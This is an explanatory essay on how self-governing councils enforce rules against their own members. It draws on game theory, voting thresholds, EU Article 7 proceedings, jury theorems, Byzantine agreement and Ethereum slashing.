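# Councils that police their own members: how a loyal majority can halt and punish defectors

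## A council that must police its own members

A council is a group whose members jointly oversee some actor, or one another, and decide by counting votes. Company boards, panels of judges and tennis club committees are all councils. Most councils answer to somebody. Shareholders can sue a board, and a higher court can overturn a panel's ruling. But no higher authority can give orders to an alliance of sovereign states or the inner circle of a ruling party. If a member of such a body breaks its rules, only the other members can do anything about it.

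A rule needs people to enforce it, and the enforcers can break it too. The usual wording of this old problem comes from *Satire 6*, a long invective against women that the Roman poet Juvenal wrote some 1,900 years ago. Old friends advise a husband to lock his wife indoors. The reply is "but who will ward the warders?", because the wife will begin with them. In a variant of the passage, the guards keep quiet in return for sex with her, and once they have joined in they cannot talk. This is an early description of collusion, an agreement among members to break the rules together.

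Some five centuries before Juvenal, Plato took the opposite view in *Republic*. Socrates says that the guardians of the ideal city must not get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The remark is about wine, but it comes during a long discussion of how to educate the guardians, and Plato relies on that education. Soon after, Socrates treats a city's need for first-rate judges as proof that it has brought its people up badly.

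In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) contrasted these two views. He thought the newspapers had already made it plain that officials need watching. He used game theory to study the open question of how far the watching can work.

### The legal game and the true game

In economics, a game is a situation in which each person's result depends on the others' choices as well as his own. An economist describes a game by listing the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each gets from every combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only his own strategy. For example, everyone driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium, because no driver gains by being the only one to move to the right.

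Hurwicz rejected the claim that a Nash equilibrium needs no police. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by switching alone to another strategy on the list, but the list usually contains only what the rules allow, which Hurwicz called the legal strategies. We want people to play this legal game, but they are actually in what he called the "true game", which also includes the illegal strategies. There, breaking the rules may benefit a player more than any legal move. For example, a council's bylaws might give each member two legal moves, voting for and voting against, while the true game also includes selling the vote and forging the minutes.

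Chess shows the difference. Myerson (2009) points out in *Fundamental theory of institutions* that either player could at any moment reach over and grab the other's king. Nothing within chess prevents this. Players refrain because it would harm their reputations in the larger game of life, so the rules of chess depend on payoffs outside the game.

When, then, do the rules hold? Hurwicz considered a demanding test, under which every illegal strategy must be worse for a player than some legal one, whatever the others do. He thought it asked too much, since a normally law-abiding person may lose by staying honest when everyone else is cheating. Myerson proposed a weaker test. Suppose that all the others keep to legal strategies, and write c₋ᵢ for what they do. The rules are enforceable if, for every such c₋ᵢ and every illegal strategy dᵢ, player i has some legal strategy cᵢ with

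Uᵢ(c₋ᵢ, cᵢ) > Uᵢ(c₋ᵢ, dᵢ),

where Uᵢ is player i's payoff. In words: as long as I expect the rest of you to obey, my best move is to obey.

Many different rulebooks can pass the weaker test within the same true game, so expectations help to decide which of them is in force. Myerson's example is a written constitution. Anyone could write a rival set of rules on a bigger piece of parchment, but everyone else would treat the attempt as treason because they expect one another to uphold the old one. More importantly for councils, the test only covers one player straying at a time, so a council can pass it and still be helpless against several members who defect together.

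### The regress, and three ways out of it

Somebody has to make illegal moves unattractive, and that person is also a player in the true game. Guards of the first level therefore need guards of the second level, who need guards of the third. Hurwicz observed that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Having each guardian look after several others does not solve the problem, because their capacity for guarding runs out. A few rules need no guardian. Hurwicz mentioned parking lots with devices that slash the tires of cars leaving by the wrong exit, but he ranked such devices as perhaps the least important case and went on to the human ones.

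Hurwicz's first answer is close to Plato's. Some people, whom he called "intervenors", value the rules for their own sake. An intervenor needs both the inclination to stop misconduct by lower guardians and the means to do so, which may be power, money or standing in the community. Glaucon in effect assumed that all guardians are like this. Hurwicz claimed only that such people exist, that they may be rare, and that well-functioning societies try to pick their judges and rulers from among them. A council that relies on this answer depends on choosing such people as members.

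Voters are another way to stop the regress. If the police and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors hold elective office, citizens can vote them out. The citizens are the third level of guardians, and the police guard them in turn, so the chain forms a loop and doesn't depend on anyone being incorruptible. Ambition can also stop corruption where there are no elections. In a case Hurwicz recounted, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs, until higher judicial officials ran a sting operation that also advanced their own careers. He gave no place or date for the story and called such evidence "casual empiricism". It shows that self-interest can stop a corrupt chain, but not how often it does.

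The circle is more useful than either answer to a council that has no electorate and cannot count on finding exceptionally honest members. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3, so three guards are enough to leave nobody unwatched. But Hurwicz added the condition that the circle succeeds if "watching" means success in producing truthful behavior. This assumes that the guards watch effectively, without explaining why they would bother to watch.

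Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, offered one answer to that doubt by designing a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, even when watching takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor saw. But Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, noted that Rahman's model includes a principal, a boss who can be trusted to pay as promised. A council with nobody above it has no such boss. They answered Juvenal that the guardians "must guard each other", and modeled Hurwicz's circle to show how.

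In the model, the members first take some action that affects them all, such as contributing to a shared project. They then audit one another in rounds, arranged in a ring. In the first round, each member may check whether his neighbor on one side did his part. In every later round, he may check whether that neighbor carried out his audit in the previous round. A bad report brings a punishment, and auditing leaves the auditor worse off. This works only if the game has no definite end. If everyone knew that round ten was the last, a selfish member would skip his audit in that round because nobody would check on him afterward. Round nine would then go unchecked as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

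A threat is *credible* if the person who makes it would still want to carry it out when the time came. The threat to audit in a known last round is not credible, since auditing would then only leave the auditor worse off. In a *repeated game*, the same players meet again and again and can respond to what happened earlier. This often makes threats credible. For example, I punish you today because I would suffer tomorrow if I did not. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next period is worth today. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payment of 10 next period is worth 9 now, and a loss of 1 in every future period adds up to 9 in today's terms. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same endless loss adds up to only 1 and deters hardly anyone. Impatience lowers the discount factor, and so does the chance that the relationship will end. In Levine and Modica's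 model, the audits follow each other so quickly that only the chance of a further round affects the discount factor.

### What a council adds to the circle

In Hurwicz's circle, each guard is watched by only one other. If guard 2 falls asleep or takes a bribe, guard 1 is alone with the treasure. Guard 3 might report guard 2, but that helps only if guard 3 is reliable and somebody believes him.

Myerson found another problem with the circle. To judge whether guard 2 is watching properly, guard 3 has to know what guard 1 has been doing, because otherwise he cannot tell whether guard 2's report of "all quiet" is true. Whoever judges guard 3 has to know all of that and more. Eventually each member must follow the affairs of all the others, and Myerson concluded that some collective judgment seems unavoidable. He had in mind the ruling faction of a state, which has no court above it. Its members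 in effect form their own court, in which each has a right to a trial before losing any privilege and all hear the evidence together, so everyone can see whether the verdict is fair. If it is not, trust within the faction may collapse, and each member may start to abuse his power while he can.

That protection matters as much for the accused as for the rules. Drawing on an older model by Gary Becker and George Stigler, Myerson explained that a powerful official stays honest only if he expects rewards he would lose if caught. Those rewards must be worth at least the gain from abuse divided by the probability of discovery. If abuse would bring 10 and the chance of discovery is one in four, the rewards must be worth at least 40. Because the office is so valuable, whoever controls appointments has a reason to convict an honest official of misconduct and sell the post to someone else, and a judge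 who decides alone can do so.

A council that votes goes further than a common hearing by ensuring that no single guard is decisive. One member cannot free a culprit by neglecting his duty or selling his vote, or condemn an innocent person out of spite. How many bad members a council can tolerate depends on its threshold, the number of votes a decision requires. However, a member who knows that his vote will probably not change the result may leave enforcement to his colleagues, who may be relying on him in the same way.

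### Defection, disagreement and honest error

This report has so far used "breaking the rules" loosely, but a council needs a sharper definition, because punishing the wrong conduct can do as much harm as punishing nobody. *What counts as defection?*, a 2020 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from the informal idea that a player defects when he raises his own payoff at the expense of the group. Formally, an action is a defection if, given what the others are doing, it leaves the player better off and lowers the group's total payoff, weighted if some members count for more than others. An action that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off is therefore never a defection.

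The post also proves that nobody can defect against a Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium no player can gain by changing his own strategy, so the first condition fails. The result applies only to the strategies on the list, and Hurwicz warned against forgetting this. A council whose legal game is in perfect equilibrium may still have a member who can profit from a move that the bylaws don't cover.

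For a council, the definition must also refer to the council's rules. *Defection* is breaking those rules for private gain at the other members' expense, and it includes refusing to enforce them. A *loyal* member investigates, reports and votes as the rules require. On any sensible reading, the rules require members to vote honestly on the evidence, which may well mean voting to acquit.

Suppose a council hears a charge against a member and a colleague votes against punishment. She may have found the evidence thin, which is disagreement, and the rules exist partly to allow it. She may have misread a document, which is an honest error that harms the others but gains her nothing. Or she may have defected, believing the charge but voting against punishment because the accused has paid her or because she wants to avoid a quarrel. The three votes look identical in the minutes, so a council that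 punishes members for how they voted will sometimes punish them for their judgment. Levine and Modica allow for similar mistakes in their model, where a member who carried out his audit still produces a bad report with some probability and is punished for it.

Dealing with a defection involves three separate acts. *Detecting* it means finding out that it is happening and who is responsible. *Halting* it means stopping it in progress, which takes away the gain. *Punishing* it means imposing a further loss on the defector. Halting protects the other members but only puts the defector back where he started, so he loses nothing by trying. If he stands to gain 10 and the council halts nine attempts out of ten without punishing any, an attempt is still worth 1 to him on average. Punishing without halting may discourage the next defector, but the other members have already borne their losses.

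### A council of five

Suppose a council has five members, A, B, C, D and E, and A can gain 10 by defecting. For instance, the five might own equal shares of something worth 20, and A might sell it for 14 and keep the money, losing only his own share of 4. If nobody halts the defection, the other four lose 4 each. Their total loss of 16 exceeds A's gain of 10, so the group as a whole is worse off.

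B, C, D and E can vote on a single motion to halt and punish A. The motion passes if at least three of the four support it, and A has no vote. If it passes, A loses the gain of 10 and a further 30 as punishment. Each member who votes for the motion loses 1, in time and in A's ill will, whether or not it passes. Those who vote against it or stay away have no such loss. Suppose first that all four have already detected what A is doing. The payoffs, measured from where everyone stood before A acted, are then as follows.

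| What happens | A | A member who votes to halt and punish | A member who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does not defect, and there is no vote | 0 | – | 0 |
| A defects, and the motion gets two votes or fewer | 10 | −5 | −4 |
| A defects, and the motion gets three or four votes | −30 | −1 | 0 |

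## How many members must stay loyal

A escapes if two of his four colleagues refuse to vote against him. If only one refuses, the other three can still pass the motion. So as long as every loyal member knows the truth and votes on it, counting votes is enough to determine how many disloyal members a council can withstand.

### Two guarantees

Suppose a council has n members and a decision needs k votes. Let f be the number of disloyal members, including the accused if he is guilty. At worst, all f of them oppose a justified motion to halt him. The n − f loyal members can still pass it on their own if n − f ≥ k, which is the same as

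f ≤ n − k.

We call this the halting guarantee. It holds whether or not the accused may vote, since he would vote against the motion anyway. To block the motion, a group needs n − k + 1 members, including the accused, which is one more than the guarantee allows.

An innocent member faces the opposite danger. In his case the f disloyal members are plotters who charge him falsely, while all the loyal members vote to acquit. The plotters need k votes and have only their own, so they fail if

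f ≤ k − 1.

Call this the protection guarantee.

With a threshold of three, a council of five keeps both guarantees as long as no more than two members are disloyal. If the council raises the threshold to four, even three disloyal members cannot punish anyone. But the council can then halt A only if the other four members are all loyal, so one friend or bribed colleague is enough to save him.

The two limits, n − k and k − 1, add up to n − 1, so each vote added to the threshold protects against one more plotter but tolerates one fewer friend of a defector. The limits are equal at k = (n + 1)/2, which is a simple majority when n is odd. A council of six cannot make them equal. With a threshold of four, it can halt a defector despite two disloyal members and protect an innocent member from three plotters. With a threshold of three, the numbers swap. A simple majority makes sense for a council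 that does not know which danger is more likely and considers both mistakes about equally bad. It fails once disloyal members are a majority, since three of them on a council of five can shield a guilty friend and punish an innocent colleague.

Classical Athens used a high threshold to protect its citizens. Once a year the assembly could exile someone for ten years, with no charge and no defense, but only if 6,000 people took part. (Historians dispute whether this meant 6,000 votes in total or 6,000 against one man.) Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on how courts can defend themselves against outside control, describes how this protection failed. The number was too large for any narrow faction to reach, until two leading politicians combined their followers to exile a third, Hyperbolus. Athens never used the procedure again. When a threshold is known, plotters can work out how many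 supporters they need, and rivals can join forces to reach it.

### A lower threshold for halting

A council can use one threshold for halting, kₕ, and another for punishing, kₚ. The halting guarantee then holds when f ≤ n − kₕ and the protection guarantee holds when f ≤ kₚ − 1, so improving one no longer weakens the other. If two votes can halt a member of our council and four can punish him, both limits rise to three. The council can halt A even if he has two allies, and three plotters cannot punish an innocent colleague.

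With a low threshold, any two plotters can halt an innocent member, and a guilty member with one ally loses his gain but escapes the punishment that would deter him. A low threshold therefore suits only halts that do little harm if mistaken.

If A really is selling the shared property, halting him saves the others 16. Suppose that halting an honest sale would cause a loss of 2 through delay. Halting is then worthwhile on average when the probability of guilt is above 2/(2 + 16), or 11%. A loses 30 if he is punished. If leaving a guilty member unpunished would lose the council 10 through later defections, it should punish only when the probability of guilt is above 30/(30 + 10), or 75%. The council needs much less certainty to halt than to punish, so it can reasonably require fewer votes to halt. If the halt froze money that the members needed to pay their staff, and a mistaken halt caused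 a loss of 32 instead of 2, the probability needed for halting would rise to 67% and most of the case for requiring fewer votes would disappear.

Similarly, South Korea's constitution lets a majority of the legislature end martial law but requires two thirds to impeach the president. A council can also let a small group halt a member for a few days and require a larger vote to extend the halt, which limits how long two plotters could halt a loyal member.

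### Article 7 of the EU Treaty

In the European Union, only the other member states can take away a state's right to vote. They can do so under Article 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* if the state breaches the Union's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law. The accused state has no vote, and under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* it doesn't count toward the total, so the other 26 states decide. A chart by ECNL (2025), a group that works on the law of non-profit organizations, gives the majorities required at the later stages. The last column below applies the halting guarantee to each stage, with n = 27.

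| Decision | Votes needed | Disloyal states it can withstand, including the accused |
|---|---|---|
| There is a clear risk of a serious breach | four fifths: 21 of 26 | 6 |
| There is a serious and persistent breach | all 26 | 1 |
| Suspend some of the state's rights | 72%: 19 of 26, with 65% of the population | 8, or fewer if they are populous |

The European Parliament must also consent to the findings of a risk and of a breach, by two thirds of the votes cast. In practice the unanimous vote is the hardest step. Once all the other governments have agreed that a breach exists, 19 of them can suspend the offender's vote, but a single ally can prevent that agreement by voting against it. Abstaining isn't enough. Unanimity protects an innocent state about as well as any rule could, because 25 plotters would still fail if the last state stayed loyal, but it also lets one ally protect a guilty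 state from punishment.

The treaty excludes only "the Member State in question", so a state that faces a case of its own can still vote in another state's case. Two accused states can therefore shield each other, and with k = 26 and f = 2, the halting guarantee fails. Excluding every accused state from both votes would prevent this, but a majority could then accuse its likely opponents first to remove their votes from later cases. A sympathetic third state could also still block both cases.

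The European Commission opened a case against Poland in 2017, and the Parliament opened one against Hungary in 2018. Neither reached the stage of sanctions, as LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026) recounts. For almost six years, each country had a veto over a finding against the other. The veto may not fully explain the outcome, though, because nobody ever tested it. The Hungarian case never left its first stage, where 21 votes would have been enough. Governments may have seen no point in starting something that one state could stop, or too few of them may have wanted to start it.

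Elections in Poland and Hungary ended the disputes that the council had been unable to resolve. The Polish case closed in May 2024, after a coalition under Donald Tusk had replaced the government that provoked it. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán lost the election of April 2026 to Péter Magyar after sixteen years in power. By November, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac, no u Bruxellesu nema suglasnosti*, the new government had changed more than a hundred laws, and the EU had released billions of euros that it had earlier frozen. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian social democrat, told the Parliament that Orbán's system collapsed because the funds stopped in 2022. She is his political opponent, and an election has many causes, but her account fits the voting rules, since the freeze that took effect did not require unanimity and a single ally could not block it.

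In early December 2026, Hungary's case was the only one still open. The Commission cannot close it. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, said that only the Parliament could withdraw the case and only the Council, where the governments sit, could end its discussions of it, according to Європейська правда's *В Еврокомиссии напомнили, что не могут сами прекратить процедуру против Венгрии* (2026). To withdraw it, the Parliament needs a two-thirds majority, which LB.ua puts at 480 of its 719 members. The European People's Party, to which Magyar's party belongs, wants to close the case and has 184 seats. Three groups further to the right, which always opposed the procedure, have almost 200. The remaining votes, roughly a hundred, would have to come from the social democrats and the liberals.

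In a debate on November 24, the social democrats and the Greens thought it was too early to close the case. The liberals' position is less clear. tportal counted them among the reluctant, while ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026) quoted a leading liberal, Sophie Wilmès, in favor of reconsidering the case as an encouragement, though not a blank check. The Parliament planned to vote at its December session, according to a party statement in Gondola's *A Patrióták a Magyarországgal szembeni 7-es cikk szerinti eljárás azonnali lezárását követelik* (2026). If every member votes, 240 of them can keep the case open, because a high threshold protects whatever is already in place, in this case the accusation.

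In 2022 the Parliament asked for a reform of Article 7 as part of a larger set of treaty changes, which EUROPEUM, a Czech policy institute, describes. But every member state has to ratify a treaty change, so a state that benefits from the veto can stop the others from abolishing it.

### When loyal members make mistakes

Both guarantees assume that loyal members know who is guilty. Suppose each of A's four colleagues is loyal but judges correctly only 80% of the time, independently of the others. The council punishes a guilty A if three or four of them vote to do so. The probability of exactly three votes is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2, because any one of the four may be the one who errs, and the probability of four is 0.8⁴. Each is about 41%, for a total of 82%. The council punishes an innocent A only if three or four colleagues err, which has a probability of 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴, or 2.7%.

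| Votes needed | Disloyal members the council can withstand when halting | Plotters it can withstand | Chance of punishing a guilty member | Chance of punishing an innocent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 97% | 18% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 82% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 41% | 0.2% |

The threshold of three votes makes a single disloyal colleague harmless only if the others never make honest mistakes. If a guilty A has bribed one of the four colleagues, the other three must all judge correctly to reach three votes, and the chance of punishing A falls from 82% to 51%. If one colleague is instead plotting against an innocent A, he needs only two others to be mistaken, and the chance of a wrongful punishment rises from 2.7% to 10%.

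In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published the jury theorem, which shows how several fallible judges can do better than one. If each member is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, then a majority is right more often than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 80% of the time, a majority of three judges is right 90% of the time, a majority of five 94%, and a majority of eleven almost 99%. If members are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the verdict worse.

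How well a threshold protects innocent members depends mostly on whether their colleagues judge independently. Suppose all four colleagues adopt the view of the same investigator, who is right 80% of the time. They now punish the guilty 80% of the time and the innocent 20% of the time, whatever the threshold, because all four always vote the same way. Even if they copy one source in only a quarter of cases and judge independently in the rest, the chance of punishing an innocent member rises from 2.7% to 7% (0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2.7%). The chance of punishing a guilty one hardly changes. Shared errors therefore mostly hurt the innocent, and a council that wants its threshold to protect them should have members examine the evidence separately before discussing it.

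### When everybody agrees

If members may share an error, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a divided one. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated this for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. They used rates from earlier experiments, in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They then added a small chance that the line-up is biased, for example because the suspect looks different from everyone else in it. In a biased line-up, their model has each witness picking the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

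At first, each witness who agrees makes guilt more likely. But a long run of agreement is rare in a fair line-up, even when the suspect is guilty, and common in a biased one. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely and one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt is about 98.3% after three unanimous witnesses and 99.7% after five, but falls to 97.7% after ten. If one in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses brings it to 95%.

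The Sanhedrin, the ancient court of Jewish law, had a rule that fits this result. It tried ordinary capital cases before 23 judges. A majority of one was enough to acquit, but a conviction took at least 13 votes. If all 23 voted to convict, the accused went free. The Talmud's explanation, quoted by Gunn and colleagues, is that the court must wait until the next day before sentencing in the hope of finding new points for the defense. Dewan instead reads the rule as a safeguard against capture, in which a powerful outsider dictates the verdict.

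In his model, the judges are free with probability 1 − λ, and each then votes correctly with probability p. With probability λ somebody has captured the court, and every judge votes to convict whatever the truth. We can apply this to our four colleagues with p = 0.8. In a free council, each vote to punish multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each vote to acquit divides them by 4. A 3–1 vote therefore multiplies the odds by 16, and a 4–0 vote would multiply them by 256 if capture were impossible. Since capture also produces 4–0, the correct factor for a unanimous vote is

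[(1 − λ)p⁴ + λ] / [(1 − λ)(1 − p)⁴ + λ].

If λ, the risk of capture, is 5%, a 4–0 vote multiplies the odds of guilt by only 8.5, about half as much as a 3–1 vote. The two votes are equally strong evidence when λ is about 2.5%. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand and the council punishes only at odds of 10 to 1 or better, then at a 5% risk it should acquit after a 4–0 vote but punish after a 3–1 vote, because the single dissent shows that the members were free to disagree.

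A rule that acquits the defendant when all the judges vote to convict can also discourage outsiders from trying to capture the court. An outsider who forces every judge to vote for conviction gets an acquittal instead. To get a conviction, he must also stage a dissent, and the Sanhedrin's procedure made this difficult. Scribes wrote down each judge's reasons, so the false dissenter had to invent an argument that would stand up to examination. The court also reconsidered overnight, which gave the dissenter time to confess. The most junior judges voted first so that they could not copy their seniors. Larger benches also raised the cost of capture. In Dewan's example, suborning a judge costs 1 and staging a dissent costs 2. A court of nine then deters an outsider who values the conviction at 10, and a court of 21 deters one who values it at 22.

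In a small council, however, acquitting on unanimity would free many guilty members. Four honest colleagues with 80% accuracy all vote against a guilty member 41% of the time, so the rule would free half of the guilty members whom a threshold of three would otherwise punish. A panel of 23 such judges would unanimously convict a guilty person only 0.6% of the time, so the rule would rarely free one. A council of five would do better to treat a 4–0 vote as a reason to check the evidence again.

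The rule also gives a loyal judge a reason to misreport his opinion. If 22 judges have voted to convict and the last one agrees with them, he must vote to acquit to get the conviction. Dewan counts this in the rule's favor, because an honest court still gets the verdict it wants. But a lone dissent is then weaker evidence that the court is free, because the dissenter may favor conviction.

The argument depends on captured courts voting unanimously whether or not the accused is guilty. If outsiders put pressure on courts only when the accused was guilty, a unanimous vote would be strong evidence of guilt. The argument also fails when an outsider packs a court with a reliable majority, because the remaining judges can then dissent without changing the verdict. Dewan's example is Poland's Constitutional Tribunal after 2015. The governing party needed only a majority there, so a rule against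 unanimous verdicts would not have stopped it. The evidence on the Sanhedrin consists of legal texts, which show that its procedure is coherent as a defense against capture, but not that it ever prevented capture.

### When members tell different stories

So far every member has cast one vote that all the others can see. This is easy with a show of hands but harder when members write to one another, because a disloyal member can then send a yes vote to some members and a no vote to others.

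Suppose a council of five must decide by letter whether to release a payment, and three votes are enough for either answer. Four members are loyal, of whom B and C vote to release it and D and E vote to withhold it. The disloyal member, A, writes to B and C that he votes to release it, and to D and E that he votes to withhold it. B and C count three votes for release and pay. D and E count three votes for withholding and promise the money to somebody else. One disloyal member has made the council reach contradictory decisions, although both guarantees were supposed to withstand two disloyal members.

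The four honest members could expose A by comparing his letters. But if the mail is slow and nobody knows how slow, B cannot tell whether D's silence means delay or disloyalty. If B waits to hear from everyone, one disloyal member can hold up the council forever by never writing. To be sure of reaching a decision when f of its n members are disloyal, the council must be able to act on n − f votes.

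A *quorum* here is a group large enough to settle the matter. Two quorums of n − f members each must overlap in at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members. At worst, all f disloyal members are in the overlap. If the overlap also contains at least one loyal member, then the two quorums cannot reach contradictory decisions, because a loyal member votes only one way. This requires n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or

n ≥ 3f + 1.

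A council of five can therefore withstand only one disloyal member, and it needs a threshold of four. A council needs seven members and a threshold of five to withstand two. The vote on A's own case is a little easier because A is excluded. That leaves four colleagues with a threshold of three, which satisfies the bound if one of them is disloyal. But the council must first agree that A is the accused, and A may have a vote on that.

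The computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that no procedure can beat this bound if members cannot sign their messages. They later made the problem famous with a story about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree by messenger whether to attack a city. The simplest case has three generals and one traitor. A, the traitor, tells B to attack and C to retreat. C truthfully tells B that A ordered a retreat. B would have received the same two messages if A had ordered both to attack and C had lied, so he cannot know whom to believe. Signatures solve this puzzle because C can show B the signed order. With signatures and a known limit on message delays, loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors. Without such a limit, the bound of 3f + 1 holds even with signatures.

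The overlap of quorums can also identify the culprits. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator. Participants called validators put down a deposit and sign votes on which entries are final. A decision needs two thirds of the votes, weighted by deposit. Suppose 900 validators with equal deposits finalize two contradictory versions of the ledger. Each version needs at least 600 signatures. Together they need at least 1,200 signatures from 900 validators, so at least 300 validators, a third of the total, signed both. Anyone can present a validator's two signatures as proof, and the software then expels the validator and takes part of its deposit. This penalty, called *slashing*, also applies to validators who contradict themselves across different rounds of voting. The fine grows with the number of validators who offend at around the same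 time, and if a third of them do, each can lose the whole deposit.

Slashing requires no judgment about motives or credibility, because the two contradictory signatures prove the offence. It does require enough honest validators to continue with a version of the ledger that accepts the proof. It also cannot punish validators who refuse to vote, since they have signed nothing contradictory. If more than a third of the validators stay silent, nothing becomes final. Ethereum then gradually drains the silent validators' deposits until the remaining validators again hold two thirds of the total. Honest validators whose connections have failed also lose money, because the software cannot distinguish them from saboteurs.

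## Why a member would investigate, report and vote to punish

Ethereum's software fines a validator automatically, but in most councils the members have to vote for a punishment. The halting guarantee rests on the assumption that loyal members will do so. Would they still do so if they cared only about their own payoffs? Suppose A has defected, B, C, D and E all know it, and the five will never deal with one another again after this vote. Nobody can later reward or punish a member for how he voted.

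### Four colleagues and three votes

In the example, the motion against A needs three votes out of four. A member who votes for it loses 1, and if it fails, each of the four loses 4.

If B expects nobody else to vote, she expects the motion to fail whether or not she votes. Voting would make her lose 5 instead of 4, so she doesn't vote either. The same reasoning applies to C, D and E, so nobody voting is a Nash equilibrium. A goes unpunished, although any three of his colleagues could have stopped him by giving up 1 each.

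Now suppose B expects C and D to vote and E to stay away. Her vote is then *pivotal*, meaning that it changes the outcome given how the others vote. If she votes, the motion passes and she loses 1. If she doesn't, it fails and she loses 4. So B votes, and C and D vote for the same reason. E stays away because the motion passes without him. Exactly three votes is therefore also an equilibrium, with four versions, one for each member who might stay away. Four votes is not an equilibrium, since any of the four could save 1 by staying away without changing the result.

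E does best of all. Economists call his behavior *second-order free-riding*: he enjoys the benefits of enforcement while leaving its cost to others. Everyone would like to be E, and if nothing settles who it will be, each member has to guess what the others will do. Suppose that each votes with the same probability p, independently of the rest. B's vote is pivotal if exactly two of the other three vote, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p). A pivotal vote saves her 4 and every vote costs her 1, so she is indifferent between voting and staying away when

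4 × 3p²(1 − p) = 1.

This has two solutions between 0 and 1, at about 0.36 and 0.90. Each gives a *mixed* equilibrium, in which the members choose at random because both options are equally good for them.

| Equilibrium | Chance that the motion passes | Average loss of each colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody votes | 0% | 4 |
| Each votes with probability 0.36 | 14% | 3.8 |
| Each votes with probability 0.90 | 94% | 1.1 |
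| Exactly three vote | 100% | 0.75 |

B should vote only if she thinks each colleague will vote with a probability between the two solutions, 0.36 and 0.90. Below that range the motion is probably hopeless, and above it the motion will probably pass without her. This makes 0.36 a tipping point. If everyone expects the others to vote 30% of the time, everyone prefers to stay away and participation falls to zero. If everyone expects 40%, everyone prefers to vote and participation rises toward 90%, even though the members and their payoffs are the same. A would also behave differently, since he would gain from defecting if he expected the motion to pass 14% of the time and lose if he expected 94%.

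So a majority with good reason to punish A may still let him go, because each member expects the others to do so. Reducing what a member loses by voting doesn't fully solve this. Even if he lost nothing, he would gain nothing by voting if he expected no one else to vote. A fine of more than 1 for not voting would get members to vote, but somebody would have to impose it.

Clear expectations also allow a council to bear a heavier burden. When members are guessing whether the others will vote, a vote is pivotal at most 4/9 of the time, a maximum reached when each votes with a probability of two thirds. If the burden of voting is more than 4 × 4/9, or about 1.8, the two mixed equilibria disappear. But three members who are sure of one another will vote as long as the burden on each is less than 4.

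### Telling members what to expect

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term *focal point* for anything that leads people to expect one of several equilibria by drawing their attention to it. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, gives an example in which two peasants arrive at the same ripe field. Each can claim the harvest or leave it to the other. If only one claims it, he gets all of it. If both do, they fight and end up worse off than if they had got nothing. It is an equilibrium for either peasant to claim the harvest and the other to give way. A leader whom both recognize can settle the matter by pointing at one of them. He needs no soldiers, because the other peasant would only get a fight by claiming too.

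A council's bylaws can do the same by naming the voters. Suppose they assign the vote to the three longest-serving colleagues of the accused. Each knows that the motion fails without his vote, so each votes. This rule leaves no spare votes, so if each of the three turns up 90% of the time, the motion passes only 73% of the time. If all four colleagues could vote and turned up that often, the motion would pass 95% of the time. But each member would have less reason to come, because his vote would decide the outcome only 24% of the time, and voting is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 25%.

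Members find it harder to coordinate when a defection doesn't hurt them equally. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modeled the policing of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Citizens can restrain a government if enough of them act together, but he found that differences in their situations make this hard without some central direction. A ruler can exploit these differences by wronging one group and leaving another alone.

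In our council, suppose A takes 8 each from B and C and nothing from D and E. The total loss is still 16. B and C would vote to punish A, but they need a third vote, and D or E would lose 1 and gain nothing by providing it. B and C can foresee this, so they don't vote either. The only equilibrium is now that nobody votes. D might still join them if he thought A would take from him next, but that can't happen when there is only a single case.

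Weingast concluded that a stable democracy has to be *self-enforcing*, by which he meant that officials respect the limits on their power out of self-interest. Respecting the limits is in their interest if they expect other groups to join the resistance when they offend against one group.

### Why a ruler might want a council that can depose him

Myerson's paper explains how such a limit could arise even under an autocrat. In its example, a ruler collects an island's revenue but must now and then fight off a challenger. He needs captains to fight for him and promises to pay them after the victory, but once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money. If the captains foresee this, they won't fight for him.

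Whether captains trust a ruler depends on what would happen if he cheated one of them. An absolute ruler deals with each captain separately, so he loses only the support of the captain he cheated. If the captains meet regularly at court, they all learn of the offense. In what Myerson calls a weak court, none of them will fight for the ruler again, but he stays in power until the next challenger arrives. In a strong court, the captains bring him down at once.

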